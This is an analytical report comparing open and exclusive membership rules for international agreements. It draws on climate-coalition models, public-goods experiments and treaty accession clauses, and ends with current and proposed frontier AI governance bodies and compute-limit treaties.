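Without transfers, an agreement can last only if its members have some right to refuse applicants. Refusal keeps out regions whose entry would drive others away, as in the three-country example. Even with this right, a single agreement captures at most 6 per cent of the possible gain, and four agreements capture only 15 per cent.

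The gap between majority and unanimous accession in the table probably depends on how tied votes are treated. Finus and colleagues define majority accession as requiring more than half of the votes, so both members of a pair must agree to admit an applicant, just as under unanimity. Yet they mark the pair of China and the energy exporters as stable only under unanimous accession, so their calculation probably admitted applicants on a tied vote. Under the definition as written, majority accession would also reach 7,204, and the two voting rules would give the same result when only one agreement can exist.

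### Transfers achieve more than refusal

The most successful of the four sharing rules first gives each coalition member what it would have had without any cooperation. It then divides the coalition's additional gain among the members in proportion to their gross domestic product. In a coalition of the European Union and China, the Union gets about 90 per cent of the additional gain and China about 10 per cent. China still receives a payment from the Union, because the first step compensates it for its large emissions cuts.

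Under the GDP rule with open entry, the pair captures 24 per cent of the possible gain. That is four times what a single agreement achieves with unanimous accession and no transfers, and more than the 15 per cent from several agreements. If only one agreement can exist, adding a vote on applicants does not change this result, because the same pair is stable under all three entry rules.

The other sharing rules do worse. With open entry and one agreement, sharing the gain equally captures 13 per cent, a rule that favours regions with low income per head captures 9 per cent, and sharing by population captures 6 per cent. Each does at least as well as a single agreement under unanimous accession without transfers, but none reaches the 15 per cent that several such agreements can achieve. Whether payments do better than refusal therefore depends on the sharing rule.

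Finus and colleagues attribute the GDP rule's success to its moderate payments. The other three rules require large transfers from rich regions to poor ones, which they say makes agreements between rich and poor regions unstable. The size of the transfers can't be the whole explanation for a pair, because a region that leaves a pair goes back to its payoff without cooperation, and all four rules give each member that payoff plus some share of the gain. So neither the European Union nor China would leave their pair under any of the rules, and the difference must come from outsiders. Under the GDP rule, no other region gains by joining. Under the other three, at least one would gain, and both members would welcome it, but no larger agreement that includes them both is stable.

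The result for open entry also requires that only one agreement can exist at a time. If several can coexist, open entry leaves no stable agreement under any of the sharing rules, because members can switch coalitions without permission. Giving members a vote blocks many of these moves. In STACO with transfers, exclusive membership contributes most by allowing several agreements to exist side by side, and the best combination raises the share from 24 to 33 per cent.

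In the STACO model, the coalition of industrialised regions that accepted targets under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is unstable under every combination of entry rule and sharing rule tested, with or without the United States. It would have captured 28 per cent of the possible gain with the United States and 18 per cent without it.

### The older estimate and better designs for open entry

Finus reports results from the same model in his 2008 review, but with an older benefit estimate of $37.40 per tonne. His welfare figures are therefore much lower, ranging from $1,960 billion without cooperation to $6,031 billion with full cooperation, and are not directly comparable with those above. The shares barely change. The European Union and China again capture 24 per cent under open entry and the GDP rule. Without transfers, the best single agreement captures 4 per cent under majority accession and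 6 per cent under unanimous accession, and several agreements under unanimous accession capture 12 per cent instead of 15. An earlier study with STACO also ranked unanimous accession above majority accession, and both above open entry.

The review includes two designs for open entry that do better than the GDP rule. One, which shares the gain in proportion to current emissions, supports an agreement among the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters that captures 36 per cent of the possible gain (again a calculated figure).

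In the other design, each member proposes the same percentage cut for everyone, and the coalition adopts the median proposal instead of doing what is best for its members combined. Members may then trade their emission allowances, so that the cuts are made where they are cheapest. The best stable agreement consists of the United States, the European Union, China and India, and captures 38 per cent. Three other agreements are also stable, and the average over all four is 26 per cent. If members adopt the lowest proposal instead, the average rises to 30 per cent, because more regions stay in when the required cut is smaller.

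The best result under each design beats the 33 per cent from exclusive entry with several agreements and GDP transfers, although the benefit estimates differ, which makes a close comparison unsafe. Open entry could perhaps do better still. Finus and colleagues point out that when only one agreement can exist, economists know how to construct sharing rules that stabilise the best agreement any such rule could stabilise. Nobody had yet done this for several agreements.

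### A second model with six regions

Eyckmans and Finus made a similar comparison with the CLIMNEG World Simulation Model, which closely resembles William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's model of climate and economic growth. It has only six regions: the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Each region decides every decade, for about 350 years, how much to invest and how far to cut emissions. Warming reduces output, and a region's welfare is its discounted consumption. Where there are transfers, each member receives the payoff it would get without cooperation, plus a share of the gain from cooperating. Members that suffer more damage from warming get a larger share.

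Eyckmans and Finus solved the model for all 203 possible coalition structures. Full cooperation raises world consumption by only about half a per cent, so the share of that gain a structure achieves is more informative than the totals. The table gives this share, again calculated by arithmetic, for the best stable structure.

| Transfers | Agreements allowed | Open | Majority accession | Unanimous accession |
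|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | One | 0% | 57% | 61% |
| No | Several | 0% | 58% | 61% |
| Yes | One | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Yes | Several | 68% | 74% | 74% |

Without transfers, neither model supports an agreement under open entry, but both support one under a vote on applicants. Transfers make open entry workable, though the best results come from combining transfers, votes on applicants and several agreements. Neither full cooperation nor the Kyoto coalition is ever stable in either model.

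Results from calibrated climate models differ on whether open entry with transfers always does better than exclusive entry without them. In CLIMNEG, if only one agreement can exist, open entry with transfers captures 57 per cent and unanimous accession without transfers captures 61. If several agreements can exist, open entry with transfers captures 68 per cent, against 61. In STACO, by contrast, open entry with transfers worked only when there was a single agreement. This may be partly because only Eyckmans and Finus let a lone region refuse a partner under "open" entry.

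The high shares in CLIMNEG also come partly from how Eyckmans and Finus model "rest of the world", a region with 59 per cent of the world's population in 1990. When this region stands alone, they reduce the damage it takes into account, because it consists of many countries that free-ride on one another. When it joins a coalition, they restore the full damage estimate, as if all those countries had begun to cooperate. Every stable agreement or set of agreements in their results, with or without transfers, includes this region. Some of the apparent success of two- and three-member agreements therefore comes from assumed cooperation among the many countries within it. STACO divides the world more finely, and its much lower shares are probably the better guide to what a few regions can achieve.

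### The best outcome and the likely outcome

Both studies conclude that exclusive membership is better than open membership. Every structure that is stable under open membership is also stable under exclusive membership, so the best stable outcome under exclusive membership can't be worse. The models can also show how large the improvement is and how the other stable structures compare.

In CLIMNEG with transfers and several agreements, open entry leaves exactly one stable structure, which captures 68 per cent of the possible gain. Under exclusive entry, that structure remains stable and so do four others, which capture 74, 67, 66 and 56 per cent. If all five were equally likely, exclusive entry would yield 66 per cent on average, slightly less than open entry. Preferring exclusive entry because of the 74 per cent structure therefore also requires an explanation of how the regions would reach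 it.

STACO gives firmer support. With GDP transfers and several agreements allowed, seven structures are stable under exclusive entry. They capture 25 to 33 per cent of the possible gain over no cooperation, with an average of 29 per cent. Even the worst does slightly better than the single agreement under open entry. Without transfers, eight structures are stable under unanimous accession when several agreements are allowed, and all of them capture between 10 and 15 per cent of the possible gain.

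A large membership does not indicate success in either model. In STACO, a coalition of the European Union and China achieves more than four agreements with a total of nine members achieve without transfers. It matters more which regions belong. Regions that can cut emissions cheaply keep the coalition's costs down, while those that benefit greatly from cuts push it to cut more.

### Limits of the evidence

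The cost and benefit estimates are now more than twenty years old. Halving the benefit per tonne hardly changes which coalitions are stable, but Finus and colleagues expected different estimates for individual regions to change the membership. For example, they expected China to become more willing to join industrialised countries if environmental damage in China came to carry more weight. The pairs in the tables are therefore not forecasts. Finus recommends drawing only qualitative conclusions from such models, and notes that the predicted memberships match neither the Kyoto Protocol nor what most observers expect.

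Both models assume that members comply and that each region decides whether to join only once, for a century or more, with full knowledge of the consequences. A government that could leave after an election, or join after seeing how others fared, would face different incentives. In STACO each region's emissions cuts are also constant over time, whereas in CLIMNEG they can vary by decade.

Rival objectives may also matter, but the models' payoffs include only the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, so a region can't gain influence by joining or lose trade by staying out. Finus and colleagues suggest that concessions on trade or research could balance unequal interests as payments do, but they did not test this. Their models also have no rule that dissolves the agreement when one member leaves.

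No comparable test of entry rules with newer estimates seems to have appeared since 2020. Recent calibrated work has instead changed the assumption about how far ahead countries look. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022) assume that countries anticipate all the credible reactions to their leaving an agreement, including moves by groups. Countries in their model of growth and climate can differ in capital, productivity and fossil fuel reserves, and several coalitions can exist together. In a simplified version with only exhaustible fuel and very patient governments, the stable coalition sizes are numbers from the series 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, provided there are fewer than 78 countries. From 7 onwards, each number is the sum of the three before it.

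These coalitions are much larger than the usual test of stability allows. Vosooghi and colleagues attribute the difference to foresight, since the usual test assumes that the other members keep cooperating after one leaves, which makes leaving look more attractive. However, their model extends one by Ray and Vohra in which coalitions form by unanimous consent, while the usual test assumes a single agreement with open entry. The two approaches therefore differ in both foresight and entry rule, so comparing them can't show how much of the increase comes from each.

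## Experiments that changed the entry rule

Calibrated models show what governments would do if they calculated correctly and kept their promises. Laboratory experiments don't need either assumption, because real people make the decisions, for small amounts of real money. Experimenters can also hold the payoffs fixed and change only the entry rule.

In the experiment closest to the theory, participants acted as firms that formed coalitions to lower their production costs and then competed in the same market. *Membership Rule and Strategic Alliances* (Apesteguia, Ziegelmeyer and Pantz, 2004) compared Bloch's rule, which requires every member's consent, with Yi's open entry, which in theory brings in more firms. Other treatments charged more for forming larger coalitions, which gives firms a reason to avoid them whatever the entry rule.

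Most of the other experiments use public goods, and in several of them members choose how much to contribute after they have joined. Restricting entry can then raise a group's output both by keeping out people who would contribute little and by giving anyone who wants to get in, or stay in, a reason to contribute more. Models that assume compliance include only the effect on who joins.

### A vote on newcomers

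*Endogenous Group Formation* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2008) compared three rules: free entry and exit, restricted entry with free exit, and free entry with restricted exit. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019), a survey of 62 experiments, describes the set-up. Twelve participants could move between groups over 20 periods. A participant earned most by contributing 3 units whatever the others did, which was less than would have been best for the group. When entry or exit was restricted, a majority of the group had to approve it, and the voters could see the person's last five contributions.

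Restricted entry led to the highest contributions of the three rules, but also to smaller groups and the lowest average earnings. Because the groups produced a pure public good, a newcomer who contributed little did not reduce the members' benefit from it. By turning such people away, members kept contributions high but gave up the benefits of a larger group.

When people needed permission to leave a group, cooperation declined from the early periods. Groups tended to hold on to their most generous members, and people who were refused permission retaliated by giving less.

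Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009), in *Coming and going*, repeated the comparison with a good that becomes crowded as a group grows. At a given group size, members contributed more under restricted entry, and at a given level of contributions, groups were closer to the best size. Guido and colleagues report that total earnings also rose, but Ahn and colleagues, in their own summary, claim higher average earnings only for some individuals. Either way, the vote did better once an extra member could make the others worse off, as the theory of crowded clubs would suggest.

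### Votes on exclusion and merger

Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, criticise the payoffs in an early version of Ahn and colleagues' work as highly unusual and note that average earnings never exceeded 42.5 per cent of the social optimum. Their own experiment, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, placed participants in societies of nine, each starting as three groups of three.

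In every period, each player divided 25 tokens between a private account and the group. A kept token was worth 1 to the player, while a contributed token was worth a total of 1.455 in a group of three and 2.577 in a group of nine. Members shared that total equally, so the contributor got back only 0.485 or 0.286, respectively. A player therefore always earned more within a period by keeping everything, but if everyone contributed everything, each member earned 36.4 in a group of three and 64.4 in a group of nine.

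After every three periods, the groups could change in three steps:

1. Any player could leave its group.
2. The players who stayed could expel a member by majority vote.
3. Groups and single players could merge if at least 60 per cent of the members on each side agreed.

After 15 periods, everyone started again in new groups of three for another 15. A second version of the experiment removed the gain from having more than four members, and a control treatment kept groups fixed.

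| | Fixed groups | Votes, larger groups more productive | Votes, no gain beyond four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 63 | 54 |
| Group sizes | 3, 6 or 9 | Six or more after 46 of 56 regroupings | Six or more after 7 of 48 regroupings |
| Share of tokens given | Fell to roughly 20–30% by the end | 90.9% while votes remained | 83.9% while votes remained |
| Average pay | About $13 for 45 minutes | About $21 for 90 minutes | About $19 for 90 minutes |

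The contribution shares for the voting treatments leave out single players, and the pay in those treatments includes a $5 attendance fee.

The gap between fixed groups and voting groups is large, but we can't attribute it to the entry rule alone. Participants in the voting treatments could also leave and expel one another, and unlike participants in fixed groups, they saw how much each member had given.

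The comparison between the two voting treatments is cleaner, because they used the same rules and differed only in the value of size. The right to refuse newcomers didn't by itself keep groups small. When larger groups were worth more, members merged, and all nine players ended up together 13 times. Groups usually stayed at four or five when growing beyond four brought no further benefit.

### Better members or larger contributions?

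Each society kept the same nine members for all 15 periods, so selection could only change how they were grouped. Yet where larger groups were more productive, contributions rose from 74 per cent in the first three periods to around 90 per cent or more. Charness and Yang classify 39 of the 117 participants in the voting treatments as redeemed, meaning that they gave little at first and nearly everything later. A rule that permanently excluded these people would have lost their later contributions.

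The incentive works even on a selfish player. Suppose one belongs to a group of nine that gives everything, and one vote remains before the final three periods. If it gives nothing now, it earns 82.3 per period until the others expel it, then about 25 per period for the rest of the game. If it contributes now and stops only after the vote, it earns 64.4 per period and then 25 + 57.3z, where z is the share of their tokens that the others still give. Waiting earns more if z exceeds 31 per cent. In a group of four, z must exceed 50 per cent, because a player loses less by being expelled. Charness and Yang use this calculation to explain why large groups discipline their members more effectively.

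After the last vote, the proportion of players who gave nothing rose quickly, from 20 to 27 to 46 per cent over the final three periods of the second half. The groups' membership didn't change during those periods, so it can't explain the rise.

Similarly, in Ahn and colleagues' 2008 experiment, participants whom a group had rejected raised their contributions until a group accepted them. *Decisions on Extending Group Membership* (Grund, Harbring and colleagues, 2020) varied whether a random draw or a particular group member determined if a temporary member could stay. When a group member decided, the prospect of an extension affected the contributions of both temporary and permanent members.

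There is less evidence that free choice reliably brings cooperative people together. In their meta-analysis, Guido and colleagues found no significant difference in contributions between groups formed by participants and groups formed by experimenters. Cooperative people were also no more likely to end up together in the self-formed groups. The studies' rules differ widely, and many don't restrict entry, so this is weak evidence about a membership vote.

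An alliance that relies on volunteers may miss its most useful members. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) studied contests among three players, comparing alliances that players chose with alliances that the experimenters imposed. Members of chosen alliances were less prone to leave the effort to their partner, but the players who were ready to make the most effort preferred to stand alone. When the experimenters forced these players into an alliance, they made even more effort and their partners made less.

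### When all participants must agree

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) fixed the amount that members give. Their experiment at the University of Amsterdam had 164 participants, who played in groups of four for 20 rounds with the same partners. In each round, the players first said whether they wanted to join an organisation that would commit its members to give all 20 of their points for that round. The volunteers then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them accepted. Players who hadn't volunteered could still give nothing. Unlike in the Gamma game, players volunteered without naming who else should join.

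Each point a player contributed earned every player 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in the other, with 44 participants in each treatment. Members of the organisation split its cost of 2 points. The table shows payoffs, calculated assuming that outsiders contribute nothing, and the share of votes that succeeded. With no organisation and no contributions, everyone would receive 20 points.

| Return per point | Volunteers | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Votes that succeeded |
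|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

Three volunteers usually refused to go ahead without the fourth player. Of the organisations that formed, 83 per cent included all four players at the lower return and 68 per cent did at the higher, with average sizes of 3.82 and 3.49. If players cared only about their own points, the organisations would have been smaller. At the lower return, three volunteers would accept, because 23.3 points is more than 20, and the fourth player, knowing this, would stay out and collect 44. The same reasoning predicts a pair at the higher return.

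Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal payoffs. Their model also fits the higher acceptance rate for trios at the higher return, where players lose more by refusing on grounds of fairness.

Volunteers gave up less by refusing than the table suggests. When no organisation formed at the lower return, players still gave 4.2 points on average, leaving them with a payoff of about 22.5 each. Turning down a trio therefore lowered a volunteer's payoff by only about a point. At the higher return, the same calculation gives a loss of nearly 5 points. The partners also stayed the same for 20 rounds, so a volunteer might refuse in one round in the hope that the fourth player would join in the next. A selfish player could do that too, so we can't tell from the refusals alone how much of the behaviour was fairness and how much was bargaining.

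Whatever the motive, many participants gave up a smaller agreement when one player stayed out. This bears on the main objection to the Gamma game, that nobody would really give one up for that reason. But they did so before the agreement existed, which is more like a treaty failing to enter into force than like members dissolving one.

Unanimity also had a drawback, as players formed an organisation in only 43 per cent of rounds at the lower return and 60 per cent at the higher. The option of forming one still helped overall. At the lower return, contributions averaged 10.6 points, against 5.0 in a control treatment without organisations, and players captured 51 per cent of the possible gain in earnings, against 25 per cent. At the higher return, contributions averaged 14.1 points against 12.4, and players captured 70 per cent of the gain against 62, but neither difference was statistically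 significant.

The players in these groups needed at most four acceptances. If each volunteer has an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting, four will all accept 81 per cent of the time, but ten will all accept only 60 per cent of the time. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, tested larger groups and found that attempts to form an institution were about 45 per cent more likely to fail. They identify two obstacles, the voting rule and the growing reluctance of people who had stayed out to change their minds.

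Relaxing the voting rule may not be enough to increase cooperation. *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* compared unanimity with plurality voting in groups of ten with a return of 0.4. Under plurality, an institution was much more likely to survive the vote, but participants were much less likely to start one. The two effects cancelled out, leaving no significant difference in average contributions or efficiency.

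### From students to states

These experiments can test the logic of a rule. Suppose a theory predicts that any self-interested player would accept a profitable coalition of three. If players repeatedly refuse one in a simple game with known payoffs, that is evidence against the theory, or at least against the assumption that people consider only the current round's payoff. The experiments can also reveal effects that a model leaves out, such as rejected applicants starting to contribute more.

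These experiments can't show how large the same effects would be among governments. Participants in Amsterdam earned €23.90 on average for two hours and 20 rounds, so giving up one point by refusing meant losing a few cents. A government that rejects a partial treaty as unfair may give up far more, and it has to answer to a legislature and voters. Players in the public-goods experiments also had equal resources and could not reward or threaten one another outside the game.

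In the experiments where votes raised contributions, voters had accurate records of what people gave. Ahn and colleagues showed voters an applicant's last five contributions, and Charness and Yang showed players the exact average contribution of each member of their group. States often have to rely on inspections, intelligence or a partner's own reports to estimate what that partner has done. If they can't tell a contributor from a free-rider, a vote on membership gives states little reason to contribute more.

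Votes also succeeded more often as players gained practice with the rule. Players had fifteen rounds to learn it, which governments negotiating a treaty don't get. At the lower return in Amsterdam, votes among four volunteers succeeded 69 per cent of the time over the whole experiment but 94 per cent in the last five rounds.

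## Entry rules in treaties and frontier AI clubs

Experimenters choose the entry rule, but governments have to write their own, usually in an article or two near the end of a treaty, and the results are less tidy than the rules in the models. The rules can be compared by who may apply, who decides and by what vote, what outsiders go without, and what happens to the agreement when a member leaves.

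Who may apply for membership is a separate question from who decides on admission. A treaty can let every state in Europe apply and still give each member a veto. Publishing criteria doesn't remove that veto if the members judge whether an applicant meets them. Such a group is still an invitation-only club, because its current members decide whom to admit.

### Treaties any state may join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Any state may join if it belongs to the parent agreement, the Vienna Convention, which is open to every state. A government deposits its ratification with the United Nations, and the Protocol binds it ninety days later without a vote by the existing parties.

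Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. This minimum participation clause didn't require any particular state to ratify, so a small consumer couldn't delay the treaty by refusing. Article 4 requires parties to ban trade in the chemicals with non-parties. The ban resembles the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, except that the parties may exempt a non-party they find to be complying with the controls, so a state can avoid the penalty without joining.

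Every member of the UN has since joined. The trade ban made staying out costly and, from the early 1990s, a fund helped developing countries pay for substitutes, so open entry alone can't explain why they all joined.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has open entry without a trade ban. Any party to the UN's climate convention may join, and the agreement took effect once 55 parties producing at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had ratified it. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 thirty days after depositing a new acceptance, and left again in January 2026. The other parties had no vote on any of these moves, and the agreement stayed in force among them throughout. This is very close to the in-or-out game, where a player that leaves can expect the others to remain in the coalition.

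### Admission by consent

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty allows NATO members to invite, by unanimous agreement, any European state that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the area. Each member must also ratify the accession under its own constitution, so a single parliament can delay entry. Sweden and Finland applied together in May 2022. Finland joined within a year, but Sweden did not join until March 2024 because Turkey and Hungary delayed ratification. Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups. The US government approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey within days of the Turkish ratification.

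Turkey may have had little objection to Sweden's entry into NATO and have withheld its approval to win concessions. The accession models leave out this kind of bargaining, which a unanimity rule lets every member try.

Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, any European state that respects the Union's values and is committed to promoting them may apply to join. The member governments must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent by a majority of its members, and every member state must ratify the accession treaty. A member can decide on its own to leave under Article 50, but it must apply again under Article 49 to return. The United Kingdom, which left in 2020, would therefore need the consent of every remaining member to rejoin, whereas the United States needed thirty days to re-enter the Paris Agreement. Consent rules can therefore give members a reason not to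 leave, as well as making it harder to join.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a lower formal bar for entry. Under Article XII of its founding agreement, any state or self-governing customs territory may negotiate terms of entry, which two thirds of the members must approve. In practice, the members seek consensus first. An applicant also negotiates tariffs with each member that asks for talks, so one government can delay an application for years.

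Article XIII also lets a reluctant member accept an applicant but decline to apply WTO rules between the two of them. The United States did this with Russia for the first four months of Russia's membership in 2012. Accession votes in the theory don't offer this option, because a coalition either includes a player fully or leaves it out.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group works without a treaty. Its 48 governments agree on guidelines for exporting nuclear materials and technology, and each applies them through its own law. They admit new governments by consensus. Among other factors, they consider whether the applicant can supply the listed goods, controls its exports, and belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent regional treaty.

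India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. China led the opposition on the ground that India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India is still not a member. The group had already exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade in 2008, so membership would mostly give India a say over the rules and over later applicants, including Pakistan, which applied in the same month. Wherever admission needs consensus, admitting a state also gives it a veto over later applicants, and a member that looks ahead may refuse an applicant for that reason alone.

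### Open accession with a restricted inner tier

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 combines the two approaches. Any UN member may accede without a vote, but under Article IX, a state that joins later may take part in decision-making meetings only while it demonstrates its interest in Antarctica by doing substantial scientific research there, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The twelve original signatories don't have to pass this test.

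About half of the parties, 29 states, are now consultative parties, which make decisions under the treaty. They decide by consensus whether an applicant's research is enough and which measures to adopt. In 2024 they failed to agree on requests for consultative status from Canada and Belarus, so both countries remained parties with all the treaty's obligations but no vote.

The outer tier of this arrangement follows open membership and the inner tier follows unanimous accession with a written criterion, so no single label from the theory describes the whole. In the models, joining a coalition means sharing in its decisions, so a player can't take on the obligations without also getting a vote.

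### Forty-four required ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is also open to every state, but Article XIV delays its entry into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators wanted every state with the means to build a nuclear bomb to be a party from the start.

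India objected during the negotiations to being on the list and blocked consensus on the text. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but it still needed India's ratification to enter into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The treaty is still not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it.

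If 44 states decided independently, each with the 95 per cent chance of acceptance assumed earlier for volunteers, all of them would ratify only about 10 per cent of the time. In practice states influence each other, which probably makes unanimous ratification less likely here, since Pakistan watches India and Russia cited the United States.

The test-ban treaty's high threshold for taking effect has done real but limited harm. A global network of sensors already operates under a preparatory commission, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. However, no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. A lower threshold would have allowed inspections among the states that ratified, but it would not have bound India, Pakistan or North Korea, the only states that have announced nuclear test explosions since the treaty opened for signature.

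### AI groups that already exist

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded the entry rules of fifteen international AI bodies and agreements. They class four as open to any state, four as "values-gated" (entry depends on shared commitments such as human rights and democracy), three as regional, one as dependent on capability, and three simply as clubs. In their coding, the bodies that screen for values put more weight on rights and safety, while the open ones put more on sovereignty and development. Part of that pattern may arise because the index counts an emphasis on openness towards the sovereignty and development side.

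Guey and colleagues code the grounds for admission, but not the voting rule. Voting rules are set out in founding texts, and few AI bodies have one as exact as a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and is coded as values-gated, is an exception. States outside the Council that helped draft it could sign. Once it is in force, any other state needs an invitation, and the existing parties must consent unanimously.

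#### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI systems. These institutes began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's AI Office.

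*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a slightly different list, with Germany and Italy but without Kenya. Germany and Italy had signed an earlier statement of intent in Seoul but were not founding members. The network's entry rule is closest to exclusive membership, applied informally among governments that already work together. China is not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warn that relying heavily on the network could make China and other outsiders feel excluded from the AI summits as well.

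#### The G7 Hiroshima process and Pax Silica

The G7, a group of seven large democracies joined by the European Union, launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 and agreed on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that support the process, starting with 49 countries and regions. Its members endorse principles that the G7 wrote, much as the ordinary parties to the Antarctic Treaty accept measures they didn't vote on, although nothing in the Hiroshima process is binding.

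The G7 has no written procedure for admitting or expelling members. In 2014, when it was the G8, the other members suspended Russia by meeting without it. Unlike a coalition in the models, an informal group can remove a member, because membership amounts to being invited to the next meeting.

Pax Silica is a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, including chips, minerals and energy. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. Membership is exclusive, with the United States in the lead. For example, the American ambassador announced in January that India would receive an invitation, and India signed in February.

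#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, a year later, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be headquartered. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the founders.

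Entry stayed open after the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the number of signatories to at least 34.

Guey and colleagues class WAICO's proposed design as open to any sovereign state, with no test of values or political system. Writing before the signing, they gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structure because it had little beyond a name, a host city and a purpose. That score is now out of date, since *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement.

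The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in June that China welcomed all parties (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). This is weaker than open membership, because the WTO also welcomes applicants, but its members then negotiate with them and vote on their admission. The later signatures make open membership the closest label for WAICO so far, but the label will fit only if a state that the founders dislike can join on the same terms.

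#### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. Most distinctions between entry rules disappear when there are only two parties. Both must agree for the dialogue to exist, and either can end it by leaving, so it doesn't matter whether the remaining members would stay together. A third state could join only if both agreed, and the result would be a different forum.

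### Three proposed agreements

#### A US–China-led halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models exceed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Clusters of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s could operate only in monitored facilities.

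The draft has two tiers. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the head of a technical body. The council acts only by consensus, and each of its members can veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body can change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

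The council can expand, though presumably both founders would have to agree to each addition, as with any other decision. It may also invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because fewer parties can change the agreement faster. They leave its later composition to negotiation, and expect other powerful states to join the agreement only if doing so suits their interests.

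The outer tier is supposed to become as large as possible. States outside it would not be allowed to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Members would restrict exports to these states and could impose sanctions. If an outsider continued anyway, members could disrupt its work by other means. These measures go well beyond the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, although both fall hardest on states that continue the forbidden activity. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules and inspections without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

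#### A US-led allied partnership

Belfield describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Part of the case for pooling is cost, since he expected that by 2030 the largest run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and as much electricity as a city of a million people. The participants would first agree on a pilot, then increase investment, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

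An alliance with the United States is the first condition of entry, and rivals join last, through separate deals, if at all. This most closely resembles the exclusive membership rule. Members join mainly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose because so few firms make them. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

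The same work also describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Any state that met the standard would qualify, whether or not it was an American ally. This is closer to open membership, provided the agency applies the standard without a political vote.

#### An informal group of advanced AI states

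The host has decided whom to invite to each of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The United Kingdom invited 28 participants to the first day at Bletchley and a smaller group to the leaders' session on the second. The same participants attended the next summit, in Seoul, but France expected more than 90 countries in Paris in 2025. Velasco and colleagues think that letting the host choose keeps planning flexible but provides no continuity and may look like favouritism.

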